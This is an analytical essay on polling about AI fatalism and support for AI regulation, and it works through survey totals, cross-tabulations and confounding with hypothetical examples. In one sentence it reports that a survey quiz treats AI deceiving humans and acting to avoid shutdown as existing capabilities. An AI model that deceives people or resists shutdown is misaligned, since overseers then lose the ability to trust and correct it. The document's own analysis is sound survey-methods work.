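The extremes are not believable. A gap of +97 would mean that no adult outside the group wanted heavy regulation, and a gap of −36 would mean that all of them did, including those who weren't sure whether expert-level AI would come. But moderate gaps in either direction fit the totals. If 70% of people who expect expert-level AI and 82% of everyone else want heavy regulation, the total is 73%. The total is also 73% if the figures are 76% and 64%. The published total therefore can't show whether people who expect expert-level AI are 12 points less supportive than others or 12 points more.

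Bryson Gillette apparently asked the same 2,000 people both questions, so a cross-tabulation would show how support for regulation differs between people who expect expert-level AI and people who don't. With about 1,500 people in the first group and 500 in the second, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly five points, so the poll could detect a 12-point difference but not a 3-point one.

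The breakdowns that the firm did publish, such as those by party, age, income and knowledge of AI, are a poor substitute. When asked how expert-level AI should proceed, 57% of respondents said that nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is safe and controllable. Since 75% expect expert-level AI, at least 32% of adults both expect it and object to building it under present conditions. Repeating the calculation within each of the firm's three knowledge groups and adding up the results raises that minimum only to 34%.

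### Expecting AI and believing it unstoppable

The 75% who expect AI to be developed include an unknown number who, like the programmer in the first section, think their government could stop advanced AI and so aren't fatalists. If all of the 75% were fatalists, the survey would refute the claim that fatalists reject regulation, since at least 64% of them would support it.

The half who expected minimal safeguards sound more despairing, and the guaranteed minimum of support among them is lower. At least 46% support heavy regulation, so a majority is no longer guaranteed, and at least 28% support a pause. But they predicted only what companies and governments will do. Someone may expect weak safeguards because she thinks politicians could impose strong ones but won't. By the reasoning in the previous section, that pessimism gives her no reason to turn against a law.

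Suppose instead that a pollster had found that 20% of adults were strict fatalists. Since 27% of adults did not support heavy regulation, that group could include all of the fatalists or none of them, so support among fatalists could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The survey's totals would guarantee that most fatalists support heavy regulation only if fatalists made up more than 54% of adults.

Only 12% of adults oppose heavy regulation, so if more than 24% of adults are fatalists, most fatalists do not oppose it. They might still be indifferent or unsure, which is probably how resignation would appear in a survey. The 15% who neither supported nor opposed heavy regulation may include people who have given up on the subject, along with many who have never thought about it.

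Even proof that most fatalists support regulation would not show whether fatalism lowers support. In the hypothetical population in the first section, 57.5% of fatalists wanted regulation, compared with 70% of everyone else. High overall support can be evidence against the claim that fatalists reject regulation. But however high it is, finding out whether fatalists support regulation less requires comparing them with other people.

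Bryson Gillette asked people how likely advanced AI would be to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, two thirds of respondents put the chance at 61% or more. That chance corresponds to p in the previous section's formula, the chance of serious harm without a law. The firm reports no matching figure for q, the chance of harm with a law. Two people might both put p at 80%, while one puts q at 10% and the other at 79%. Only the second person is close to fatalism, and the published results can't distinguish the two.

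Commentators make a similar leap when they assume that separate poll totals describe the same people. RealClearPolling follows its remark that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable" with an Ipsos poll in which 63% said that AI products made them nervous and 63% reported an expectation about AI. This suggests that mostly the same people gave both answers. That may be true, but the totals guarantee only that at least 26% of adults did.

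### How the wording of a question changes the answers

A pollster might measure fatalism directly by asking people whether they agree that "AI cannot be stopped", and also ask whether they agree that "AI requires regulation". *Governing Artificial Intelligence* already uses the second question, with a scale from 1 to 7. But some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. A poll that used this format for both questions would count them as both fatalists and supporters of regulation, whatever they think.

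People who agree with every statement could reverse a poll's result. Suppose that 20 of 100 respondents do this. Of the other 80, 20 are fatalists, and half of them (10) want regulation. The remaining 60 are not fatalists, and 70% of them (42) want it. Fatalists are therefore 20 points less supportive. But the pollster also counts the 20 people who agree with everything as fatalists who want regulation. In the poll, 30 of 40 fatalists (75%) then want regulation, compared with 70% of everyone else, so fatalists look slightly more supportive.

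Agreement scales about AI do show signs of this habit. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which 2,519 adults rated their agreement with pairs of contrasting statements. In the survey, 45.4% at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, but only 34.6% disagreed that it would make life worse. So at least one adult in ten agreed with the positive statement without disagreeing with the negative one. Similarly, 34.9% agreed that AI would make life worse, but only 25.9% disagreed that it would make life better.

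Some of these people may have been hedging, because many chose the scale's neutral midpoint. Other answers don't fit with indiscriminate agreement. Nearly half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and only about a quarter agreed. Foreseeing harmful unintended outcomes, as 69.5% did, is also consistent with foreseeing valuable ones, as 51.7% did. Indiscriminate agreement is probably strong enough to distort a modest difference between fatalists and others, but not to create the large majorities for regulation.

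Polls that offer opposing options support this, since people can't agree with both sides and still favor regulation over the alternatives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters were asked to choose between policies for advanced AI, and they chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The 59% is well below the 73% in the Future of Life Institute survey, but the two surveys differ in so many ways that question format may explain only part of the difference.

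Questions with opposing options create a different problem, because a fatalist may not agree with any of them. Someone who thinks rules are useless and doesn't particularly want to promote innovation would find neither of the Rutgers answers quite right. If she settles for strict regulation because she resents the companies, the pollster counts her as wanting protection from AI's risks.

The conditions attached to a pause raise similar difficulties. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause "until stronger regulations are in place", with 16% opposed and 17% not sure. The question said that some experts had proposed the idea and mentioned no experts who opposed it, which probably raised support. It also implied that regulations are worth waiting for, which a fatalist would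 deny. Bryson Gillette's question proposed a pause until AI is proven safe. A fatalist who thinks this will never happen could read that as a permanent ban, and might welcome one even while doubting that anybody would obey it. Fatalists could therefore answer the two questions quite differently even if total support for each pause were similar.

### A reader poll on whether it is too late

In September 2025, Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* asked readers of the news site Live Science whether humanity should stop AI "before it becomes powerful enough to potentially snuff us out". Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* gives the results after 1,787 responses. Of these voters, 46% favored stopping AI now because the risks are too great, and 30% favored delaying it until proper safeguards exist. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh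 the risks, and 5% thought AI would never reach the point in question.

According to the headline above these results, readers "believe it's too late to stop the progression of AI". None of the four reported answers was that it is too late, and three quarters of the voters wanted to stop or delay AI. The headline is based on the comments under the poll, where most readers apparently thought that things had already gone too far. The four answers add up to 90%, and the article does not explain the other 10%. If the poll had a "too late" option, at most about 10% of the voters chose it.

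Adding such an option would have been a mistake, because someone can believe both that we should stop AI and that it is too late to stop it. Suppose 60 of 100 readers want AI stopped, and 35 of those 60 also think it is too late. If the poll offers only policies, 60 readers vote to stop AI. If it adds "it is too late" as an alternative and all 35 choose that instead, the vote for stopping AI falls to 25. The poll's design would then make fatalists and supporters of a halt look like separate groups, even though most of the supporters were fatalists.

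At least one commenter held both kinds of view. A reader called 3jaredsjones3 described AI as an international arms race and wrote that "There's not a good way to stop it", but called safeguards necessary in the same comment. This reader seems to be one of the people discussed in the previous section who think that AI is coming regardless but that rules could soften its effects. Another commenter, Kate Sarginson, wrote that it was too late and that she was thankful to be old. It is unclear how she would have voted on a policy.

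Neither the votes nor the comments measure public opinion. The voters were readers of a science news site who noticed the poll and felt strongly enough to answer it, and the question raised the possibility of human extinction. The number of votes doesn't correct for this. If readers who wanted to stop AI were twice as likely to vote as other readers, their 46% of the votes would correspond to only 30% of readers. The commenters selected themselves a second time, and people who think a cause is lost may be especially inclined to explain why.

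### The national polls of 2026

National polls with better samples also find a worried public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the AP-NORC poll, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that almost the same share, 63%, thought so in February. A smaller share than in the AP-NORC poll, 19%, thought the pace was about right, and 16% were not sure.

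"Too fast" is a complaint about speed and not support for a policy. A fatalist can make it as easily as an activist. Questions about regulation itself come closer to what is at issue:

- YouGov's spring survey found that 48% of adult citizens wanted AI much more regulated and 27% somewhat more, while 4% wanted less regulation.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults thought in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% that it had done too much.
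- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

None of these pollsters published separate figures on support for regulation among people who think AI can be stopped and people who think it can't. Annenberg breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI. Navigator also breaks its results down by whether people like the technology, and finds that 57% of those who love it want more regulation. YouGov asked people to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 14% chose "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent". Of the answers on YouGov's list, these are the closest to resignation, but plenty of people are indifferent to AI because it doesn't interest them.

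Several pollsters asked about confidence in government, the closest they came to measuring powerlessness. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, so at least about half of those who trusted neither party must have wanted this too.

The same calculation works with totals from two different polls, provided they describe the same population at about the same time. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 36% of people in a January Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, leaving 64% who weren't confident or didn't know. Since 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted more regulation two to three months later, roughly 60% or more of that group must have wanted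 it too. The figure is approximate because opinion may have shifted between the polls, and Fox News polled voters while YouGov polled adult citizens. Still, it makes it very unlikely that most people who doubt the government's ability have stopped wanting it to act. Again, the totals can't show whether they want it less than confident people do.

The overall percentages don't show how many people in the group closest to fatalism support more AI regulation. Navigator Research asked people which institutions they would most trust to regulate AI, and 17% trusted none of those listed, which included independent experts, a new federal agency, an international organisation and the AI companies. Someone who trusts no possible regulator has good reason to doubt that any regulation would work. The 34% of adults who did not ask for more regulation could include all of that 17% or none of them. Navigator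 could find out by comparing each person's answers to the two questions, if it asked the same people both.

Interviews with participants in the AP-NORC poll show different combinations of these views. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that "Anyone back in Washington is weak" on helping anyone but themselves, yet she complained that nobody was regulating AI companies and wanted somebody to "try to do something". Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, said that AI progresses fast on its own once it gets started and that "the speed doesn't really bother me". She sounds more like the people in the previous section who come to accept what they think is coming, though the Los Angeles Times, which carried the story, doesn't report whether she wants AI regulated.

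Public interest in AI policy has grown, whereas spreading resignation would reduce it. In Navigator Research's polls, support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The share of people who placed AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% to 21%. Annenberg's figure for "too little" regulation rose from 65% to 68% between spring and summer, a change small enough to be chance. But a trend in totals, like a single total, could hide a loss of interest among fatalists if a larger number of other people gained interest.

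A cross-tabulation would also be harder to interpret because people's answers change from month to month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer, and the correlation between a person's two answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 for the four questions it tested, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some people had changed their minds, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points between the interviews, but part of the movement is probably noise, which weakens the measured link between any two beliefs. If questions about fatalism and support each had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about −0.18 in a single survey.

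## Testing the link person by person

Researchers who have each respondent's answers can check whether the people who hold a belief are the same people who support a policy. Three teams have done this with surveys about AI from 2023. They measured how dangerous people think AI is, how much they fear or worry about it, and how far they trust governments to regulate it. None of the teams asked whether anything could prevent dangerous AI, so their results are only indirect evidence about fatalism. But the results do show how strongly such beliefs are linked to support for regulation, and how easily a third belief can hide a link.

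### Beliefs about danger

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* draws on a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements about risk, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for perceived risk. A second score measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or regulation, and a third measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines.

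The researchers then used regression, which estimates how much support differs between people who differ in one belief but are alike in the others. They also held constant respondents' demographics, their exposure to AI and their trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher on support for bans. No other belief in the model had a coefficient half as large. Some of this association may come from a habit of agreeing with every statement, since agreeing with any risk or ban item raised the score. The slowdown score includes a statement against regulation, scored in reverse, which partly corrects for the habit.

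Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,444 American adults by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Their Bayesian regression held demographics and the other AI beliefs constant. Support for pausing some AI research was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Views on the agency were not robustly linked to worry or to the perceived likelihood of extinction. Elsey and Moss plot their results instead of listing coefficients, so the strength of these links is hard to compare with the strength of those in AIMS.

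People who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction supported a pause more than other respondents did. This is evidence, at least in surveys, against the claim that expecting doom reduces support. It is weak evidence about fatalism, because someone may think extinction is likely only because she expects no pause, and be confident that a pause would prevent it.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* uses an item that sounds more fatalistic, "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". The item was part of a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. But it measures fear of an outcome, and people can fear an outcome while believing it can be prevented. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between survey answers in which the probability of each answer depends on the answers that point to it. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the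 data, within limits that the researchers set. For example, no arrow could run from an opinion about AI to a person's age or voting intention.

In this network, fear of losing control points to a person's view of the European Union's AI rules, which points to support for legal requirements on AI. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who found the rules too weak and 73% among people who found them too strict. Combining these probabilities gives support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful. The most fearful people were therefore much more likely to want stricter rules, but only slightly more likely to support legal requirements.

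The paper reports that fear explains 87.7% of the variance in people's views of the EU rules but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7% probably describes variation in the network's predictions rather than in people's answers, because by the paper's own probabilities, fear accounts for only about 9% of the variance in whether an individual calls the rules too weak.

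About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, so there was little opposition for fatalism or any other belief to explain. A yes-or-no question with such a lopsided result would also be a poor test of whether fatalism lowers support.

The German survey allows a rough check on fear control, in which frightened people who feel helpless avoid the subject. The most fearful respondents answered "don't know" about the EU rules about as often as the least fearful (8% and 9%). Fear evidently didn't make many people avoid the question, though a helpless minority could still have avoided it.

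### How an absent correlation can hide an effect

If people who dread AI tend both to think it unstoppable and to want rules, their dread can hide an effect of fatalism completely. Consider a hypothetical population in which all quantities are in standard deviations and concern about AI has a correlation of 0.4 with fatalism. Each unit of concern raises support for regulation by 0.5, close to the AIMS coefficients for perceived risk. Each unit of fatalism lowers support by 0.2. If one person is a unit more fatalistic than another, her fatalism makes her 0.2 less supportive. But she is also, on average, 0.4 units more concerned, which makes her 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 more supportive. The raw correlation between fatalism and support is

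−0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.

A pollster who compared fatalists with everyone else would find no difference in support. A regression that held concern constant would recover the −0.2 effect if the survey measured concern accurately. If the concern question had a reliability of 0.6, the regression would give about −0.11, because the survey would miss some of the fatalists' extra concern, which would still raise their support.

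AIMS contains a real case of a hidden link, and it involves the closest thing to a measure of fatalism in any of the three studies. Its score for trust in government averages the answers to three questions: how much people trust governments as part of the AI system, whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, and whether they have the power to enforce such regulation effectively. Answering no to the last two is close to fatalism, but people who do so may think that companies or protesters could stop AI, and people who answer yes may still doubt that regulation would prevent any harm.

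This score had almost no raw correlation with support (−0.05 for slowing AI down and −0.01 for bans). In the full regression, its coefficients were 0.16 and 0.12. The link was hidden because people with confidence in governments also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and saw slightly less risk. All three go with less support for slowing AI down. Multiplying each one's correlation with confidence in government by its own coefficient shows how much it hides:

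- Trust in AI companies: 0.50 × −0.14 = −0.07
- Trust in AI technologies: 0.39 × −0.18 = −0.07
- Perceived risk: −0.12 × 0.49 = −0.06

Adding these to 0.16 gives −0.04, almost exactly the raw correlation. Demographics and rounding can account for the rest.

People with less confidence in government are modestly less supportive of slowing AI down. Average support was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and each point lower in confidence goes with about 0.16 points less support. If that pattern holds down to the bottom of the confidence scale, an otherwise average person with the lowest possible confidence would score about 4.3 on support, still slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4.

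When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the question about trust, the coefficient was 0.08 for both policies. This may mean that believing governments have the power to act matters more than trusting them, as fear-appeal theory would predict if response efficacy drives support. But an average of three questions tends to be more reliable than a single question, and that difference alone could make its coefficient larger. Separate results for the two questions about power would help settle this, but the researchers did not report them.

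### When holding concern constant gives the wrong answer

A regression that controls for concern about AI can also hide part of fatalism's effect. If fatalists deny the danger to feel less afraid, as the extended parallel process model predicts, fatalism reduces their support partly by lowering their concern.

If the numbers from the hypothetical population stay the same, but each unit of fatalism now lowers concern by 0.4, then each unit reduces support by 0.2 directly and by another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through lost concern, a total of 0.4. A regression that holds concern constant compares fatalists with equally concerned non-fatalists, so it estimates only the direct effect of −0.2, which is half of the total.

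Fatalism might instead make people more concerned, since a danger nobody can prevent is more frightening than one somebody can. If each unit of fatalism raised concern by 0.4, the added concern would cancel fatalism's direct effect on support, and persuading people that AI can be stopped would leave average support unchanged. The raw correlation of zero would then be the right estimate of fatalism's overall effect, and the regression would be misleading.

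| How fatalism and concern are connected (hypothetical) | Raw correlation between fatalism and support | Regression coefficient, holding concern constant | Total effect of fatalism on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern makes people more fatalistic | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fatalism makes people more concerned | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fatalism makes people less concerned | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The regression coefficient is the same in every row, and the first two rows would produce identical survey data. A single survey can't distinguish between those two because it can't show whether concern leads to fatalism or the reverse.

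The same problem affects the AIMS result. People who think governments can control AI may trust AI companies more because they believe someone is supervising those companies. If so, holding that trust constant exaggerates how much confidence in government raises support overall. If some people are instead simply more trusting in general, holding trust in companies constant is right.

Controlling for worry raises a similar problem. Only 28% of adults in the Rethink Priorities survey worried about AI at least a fair amount in daily life, and worry was more strongly linked to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may feel more able to do something about ordinary harms such as job loss, and so think about them more. If they are right, feeling powerless reduces worry, and a regression that controlled for worry would understate how much powerlessness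 reduces support.

### When support for regulation comes first

Support for regulation can also lead to fatalism. People who want AI regulated may follow the issue closely, watch a bill fail, and conclude that nothing will ever stop the technology, yet still want it regulated.

Take a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fatalists. Regulation is supported by 40 of the fatalists (40%) and 560 of the other 900 people (62%). A governor then vetoes an AI safety bill, as California's did with SB 1047, and 150 of those 560 supporters are so disappointed that they become fatalists. Nobody changes their mind about regulation, but there are now 250 fatalists, of whom 190 (76%) support it, compared with 410 of the other 750 people (55%). A survey before the veto would find fatalists 22 points less supportive than everyone else, and a survey after it would find them 21 points more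 supportive.

The German data also don't show whether fear of AI or opinions of the EU rules came first. Among people who thought the rules were not strict enough, 60% strongly agreed that they feared AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules were appropriate. Fearful people may judge the rules more harshly, or people who find the rules weak may become afraid. The network has an arrow from fear to opinions of the rules, but the researchers acknowledge that data collected at one time cannot establish that order. Interviewing the same people before and after a law passed or failed would help establish it.

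### Knowledge as a common cause

Knowledge about AI could make people both more certain that advanced AI is coming and more eager to regulate it. In its survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of 16 possible capabilities AI already had, then divided the respondents into three groups by the number of correct answers.

| | High score (12–16 correct) | Moderate score (8–11) | Low score (0–7) |
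|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Expect someone to develop expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| Think something will prevent it | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| Say nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

High scorers are the most likely both to expect expert-level AI and to object to building it under present conditions. According to the firm, they also call more strongly for heavy regulation, while 39% of low scorers support unrestricted development. Someone who reads this table quickly might conclude that thinking AI is inevitable makes people want more regulation.

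A simpler explanation is that knowledge of AI affects both what people expect from it and whether they support regulating it. Someone who knows that AI can already write software and translate well has reason to think it will become more capable. If she also knows that AI can deceive people, she has reason to want safeguards.

The published percentages can be used to estimate how large a link knowledge could create in this way. Suppose that within each of the three groups, people who expect expert-level AI object to building it as often as people who don't. Overall, about 60% of those who expect it would then object, compared with about 57% of everyone else. They would differ only because high scorers are more common among those who expect it. The difference is small, but a survey that ignored knowledge could miss an opposite effect of the same size.

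High scorers also tend to be older and more educated than low scorers. Among high scorers, 47% are 55 or older and 53% have a college degree, while 36% of low scorers are under 35 and 78% have no degree. Older people and graduates are also more likely to expect expert-level AI, so part of the apparent effect of knowledge may come from age or education.

The test may measure alarm about AI as well as knowledge of it. The correct answer for both deceiving humans and taking action to avoid being shut down was "AI can already do this." A person who believes the worst about AI would get both right without knowing much about it. Such alarm would make people want regulation however much they knew.

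People who rate their own knowledge of AI highly seem to hold quite different opinions from people who do well on a test of its abilities. Among those who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 25% thought something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 15% of all adults, and 46% supported unrestricted development. A survey that measured only self-rated knowledge would therefore give a wrong picture of how knowledge relates to these opinions.

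In the Rethink Priorities survey, by contrast, women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but supported a pause more. The same was true of the oldest respondents compared with younger ones. So whether the groups that expect more from AI also want stricter policies depends on how a researcher divides the public. None of these comparisons shows what happens when one person's expectations change.

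They also concern whether people expect advanced AI to be developed, not whether they are fatalistic about it. A high scorer who wants AI companies to wait until their systems are controllable presumably thinks control is possible. High scorers could be the least fatalistic of the three groups even though they are the most certain that advanced AI is coming.

### Looking for resigned people in Britain

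Researchers could avoid some of these problems by identifying resigned people in a survey and asking them what they want. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a guide to public attitudes to AI for campaigners and politicians, comes close. It uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults from December 2025 and divides them into six "mindsets" according to their concern, excitement and trust, how fast they think AI is moving, and who they think will benefit from it. None of the six is a resigned group, so the survey gives no figure for how many people are resigned or how many of them support regulation. Two of the mindsets have something in common with resignation.

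The first group is the Alarmed Populists, who make up 19.5% of adults. Of these, 97% are concerned about AI and only 3% trust the government to control it. Yet at least 94% want stronger laws to make AI safe, compared with 85% of all adults. We would expect a lower share if losing faith in government made people stop wanting rules. Most haven't given up on politics either, since 57% had signed a petition in the past year.

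Disengaged Traditionalists, who make up 24.1% of adults, are more withdrawn. Two thirds are 55 or older, only 31% have used AI, and few think about it much, though 83% are concerned about it. Jeff, a retired man whom Diffusion places in this group, told a focus group, "I'm glad I'm the age I am now". His remark sounds resigned, but many others in the group may find AI irrelevant to their lives.

In the whole survey, 80% of adults distrust the government's ability to control AI. Since 85% want stronger laws, at least 81% of those who distrust the government must want them too. This limit is much tighter than the one from the American totals, and it rules out the idea that distrust turns most people against regulation.

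This result doesn't show that distrust has no effect. The question's alternative to stronger laws was relying on voluntary industry guidelines, which would appeal even less to someone who thinks AI is out of control. Concern also confounds the comparison between mindsets, because Diffusion defined them by both concern and trust. The Alarmed Populists may want laws because they are so worried, and might want them even more if they trusted the government.

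Comparisons between ethnic groups have the same weakness. In the survey, 31% of ethnic minority respondents trusted the government on AI and 79% wanted strong regulation, compared with 16% and 86% of white British respondents. Trust may not be why fewer ethnic minority respondents wanted strong regulation, since they were also more excited about AI and more likely to have used it. In AIMS, trust in governments had a raw correlation of −0.28 with support for slowing AI down, but its coefficient became slightly positive once the researchers held other beliefs constant.

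Diffusion's focus groups come closer to measuring resignation. The researchers sorted the 48 participants into Activated people, who thought institutions could act on AI and that demanding action was worthwhile, and Resigned people, who thought action would not come. They then traced how participants moved from talking about concrete things, such as ChatGPT, to what they felt was at stake. Resigned participants tended to talk about machines outrunning people, then about dread, exhaustion and losing control over their own lives. Activated participants talked more about the rich and powerful and about an industry that writes its own rules.

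The Resigned category combines people who think it is too late with people who think industry has captured the political system. The first group may be fatalists, while the second may only doubt that politicians will pass a good law. The exercise sorted people by what they said about the prospects for action, not by which policies they supported. And 48 focus-group participants can't show how common either view is in Britain.

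One participant, a policy researcher named Chioma, separated doubts about government from doubts about rules more clearly than most questionnaires do. Chioma argued that giving up on rules after giving up on government "would be surrender". Only government can make the rules, in Chioma's view, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

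## Safety rules, pauses and treaties compared

People who doubt that anyone can control AI may doubt some policies much more than others. A testing requirement can be worth having even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, because it changes what companies are allowed to release. A pause is worth having only if governments can halt development, and a treaty only if rival countries would comply. The same person could therefore have high response efficacy for one policy and low for another.

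There is no direct evidence on how fatalists' support for any of these policies compares with other people's. The AI Policy Institute and the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published their questionnaires in full, and neither asked whether anyone can stop AI or whether a pause or a treaty would work. CBS News and Fox News don't report asking this either. So there are no figures for support among people who doubt that a pause or a treaty would work, and any link between fatalism and support for a particular policy can only be inferred from how popular the policy is, who favours it and which objections respondents heard.

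### "It can't be stopped" and "others will build it"

Opponents of slowing down often say that other countries would build the technology anyway. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that people in liberal democracies should cheer for his company rather than for authoritarian governments, and Brad Smith of Microsoft has warned that China would race ahead if America slowed down. Someone who is sure that Congress could halt American development tomorrow can still think that halting alone would be a mistake, which is a strategic judgement and not fatalism. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, summed up this judgement as "they're doing it, so we have to do it" when she complained about it to the Associated Press.

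The view that nobody can stop AI is easily confused with the view that nobody should. Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, said of a June 2024 poll that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports. He may have meant that voters hold either view. His institute's polling suggests that most voters don't think stopping AI is impossible. In September 2023, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, which people would have little reason to support if they thought prevention was impossible.

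A simple calculation shows how the two views lead to different policies. Let G be the net benefit if all the leading countries halt, L the loss to America if it halts and its rivals don't, and c the chance that the rivals halt too. Halting is worthwhile if

c × G > (1 − c) × L.

Suppose a voter puts the gain from halting if rivals also halt (G) at 30, and the loss from halting if they don't (L) at 20. She should want to halt if she thinks rivals are more than 40% likely to do the same. If she gives China a 10% chance of following an American pause and a 60% chance of keeping to a treaty with inspections, the pause is worth 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15 to her, and the treaty is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = +10.

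| Hypothetical voter | G | Chance that rivals halt after a national pause | Chance that rivals halt under a treaty | Value of the pause | Value of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks rivals would ignore a pause but keep to a treaty | 30 | 10% | 60% | −15 | +10 |
| Thinks rivals would cheat on a treaty too | 30 | 10% | 10% | −15 | −15 |
| Strict fatalist | 0 | 10% | 60% | −18 | −8 |

A strict fatalist rejects both policies because she thinks even a worldwide halt would prevent nothing. A voter who believes a halt would work if everyone observed it, but expects China to cheat, would give a pollster the same answers. The pollster could distinguish the two voters by asking whether they would support a treaty that China obeyed.

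The China argument is weaker against safety rules, because they slow American companies less than a pause would and can make American systems safer whatever China does.

### How much competition with China matters to people

The share of Americans who want to compete with China depends on how the question is worded. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center's report on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% considered it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. According to the Los Angeles Times, slightly under half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China extremely or very important. But a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026 found that most thought the country must develop AI faster than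 China.

CBS attributes the very low support for stopping AI completely to the wish to compete and to hopes for medical and scientific discoveries, which are reasons people might think AI shouldn't be stopped. CBS may be right, but it gives no breakdown showing that the people who want to beat China are the ones who reject a complete stop. People who think AI can't be stopped probably wouldn't choose a complete stop either, so the poll is compatible with both explanations.

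Most of CBS's respondents wanted to slow AI down. That is compatible with wanting to outpace China if China also slows down, or if America is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought America was ahead, while 36% thought China was and 33% weren't sure. An agreement that slowed both countries might therefore suit many people who want both things, if they have thought about how to reconcile them.

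Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offers a rough check on whether people who value competing with China on AI also want to slow its development. According to an Arabic news report, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 69% of respondents thought it important to keep competing with China. On powerful AI, 30% wanted to pause development until someone could assess its safety, 47% wanted to slow it down for the same reason, 14% favoured the current pace and 5% wanted to speed it up.

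Since 69% of respondents thought competing with China important and 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown, at least 46% (69 + 77 − 100) held both views. That is two thirds of those who thought competing important, so caring about the race doesn't stop most people from wanting to slow down. It might stop them from wanting a pause, though, because the 30% who chose a pause could all come from the 31% who did not call competition important.

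People find slowing down less attractive when pollsters mention the downsides. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind. Fear of falling behind China could explain the split, and so could fatalism.

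Safety rules seem to keep more support when people hear this objection. The AI Policy Institute told voters that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. Voters preferred government safety review to a focus on rapid development by 69% to 19%. That is a much clearer result than Politico's, but the institute advocates caution on AI, and its question mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons. A fair comparison would use one survey to raise the same objection to a testing rule and to a pause.

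### Choosing between rules and a ban

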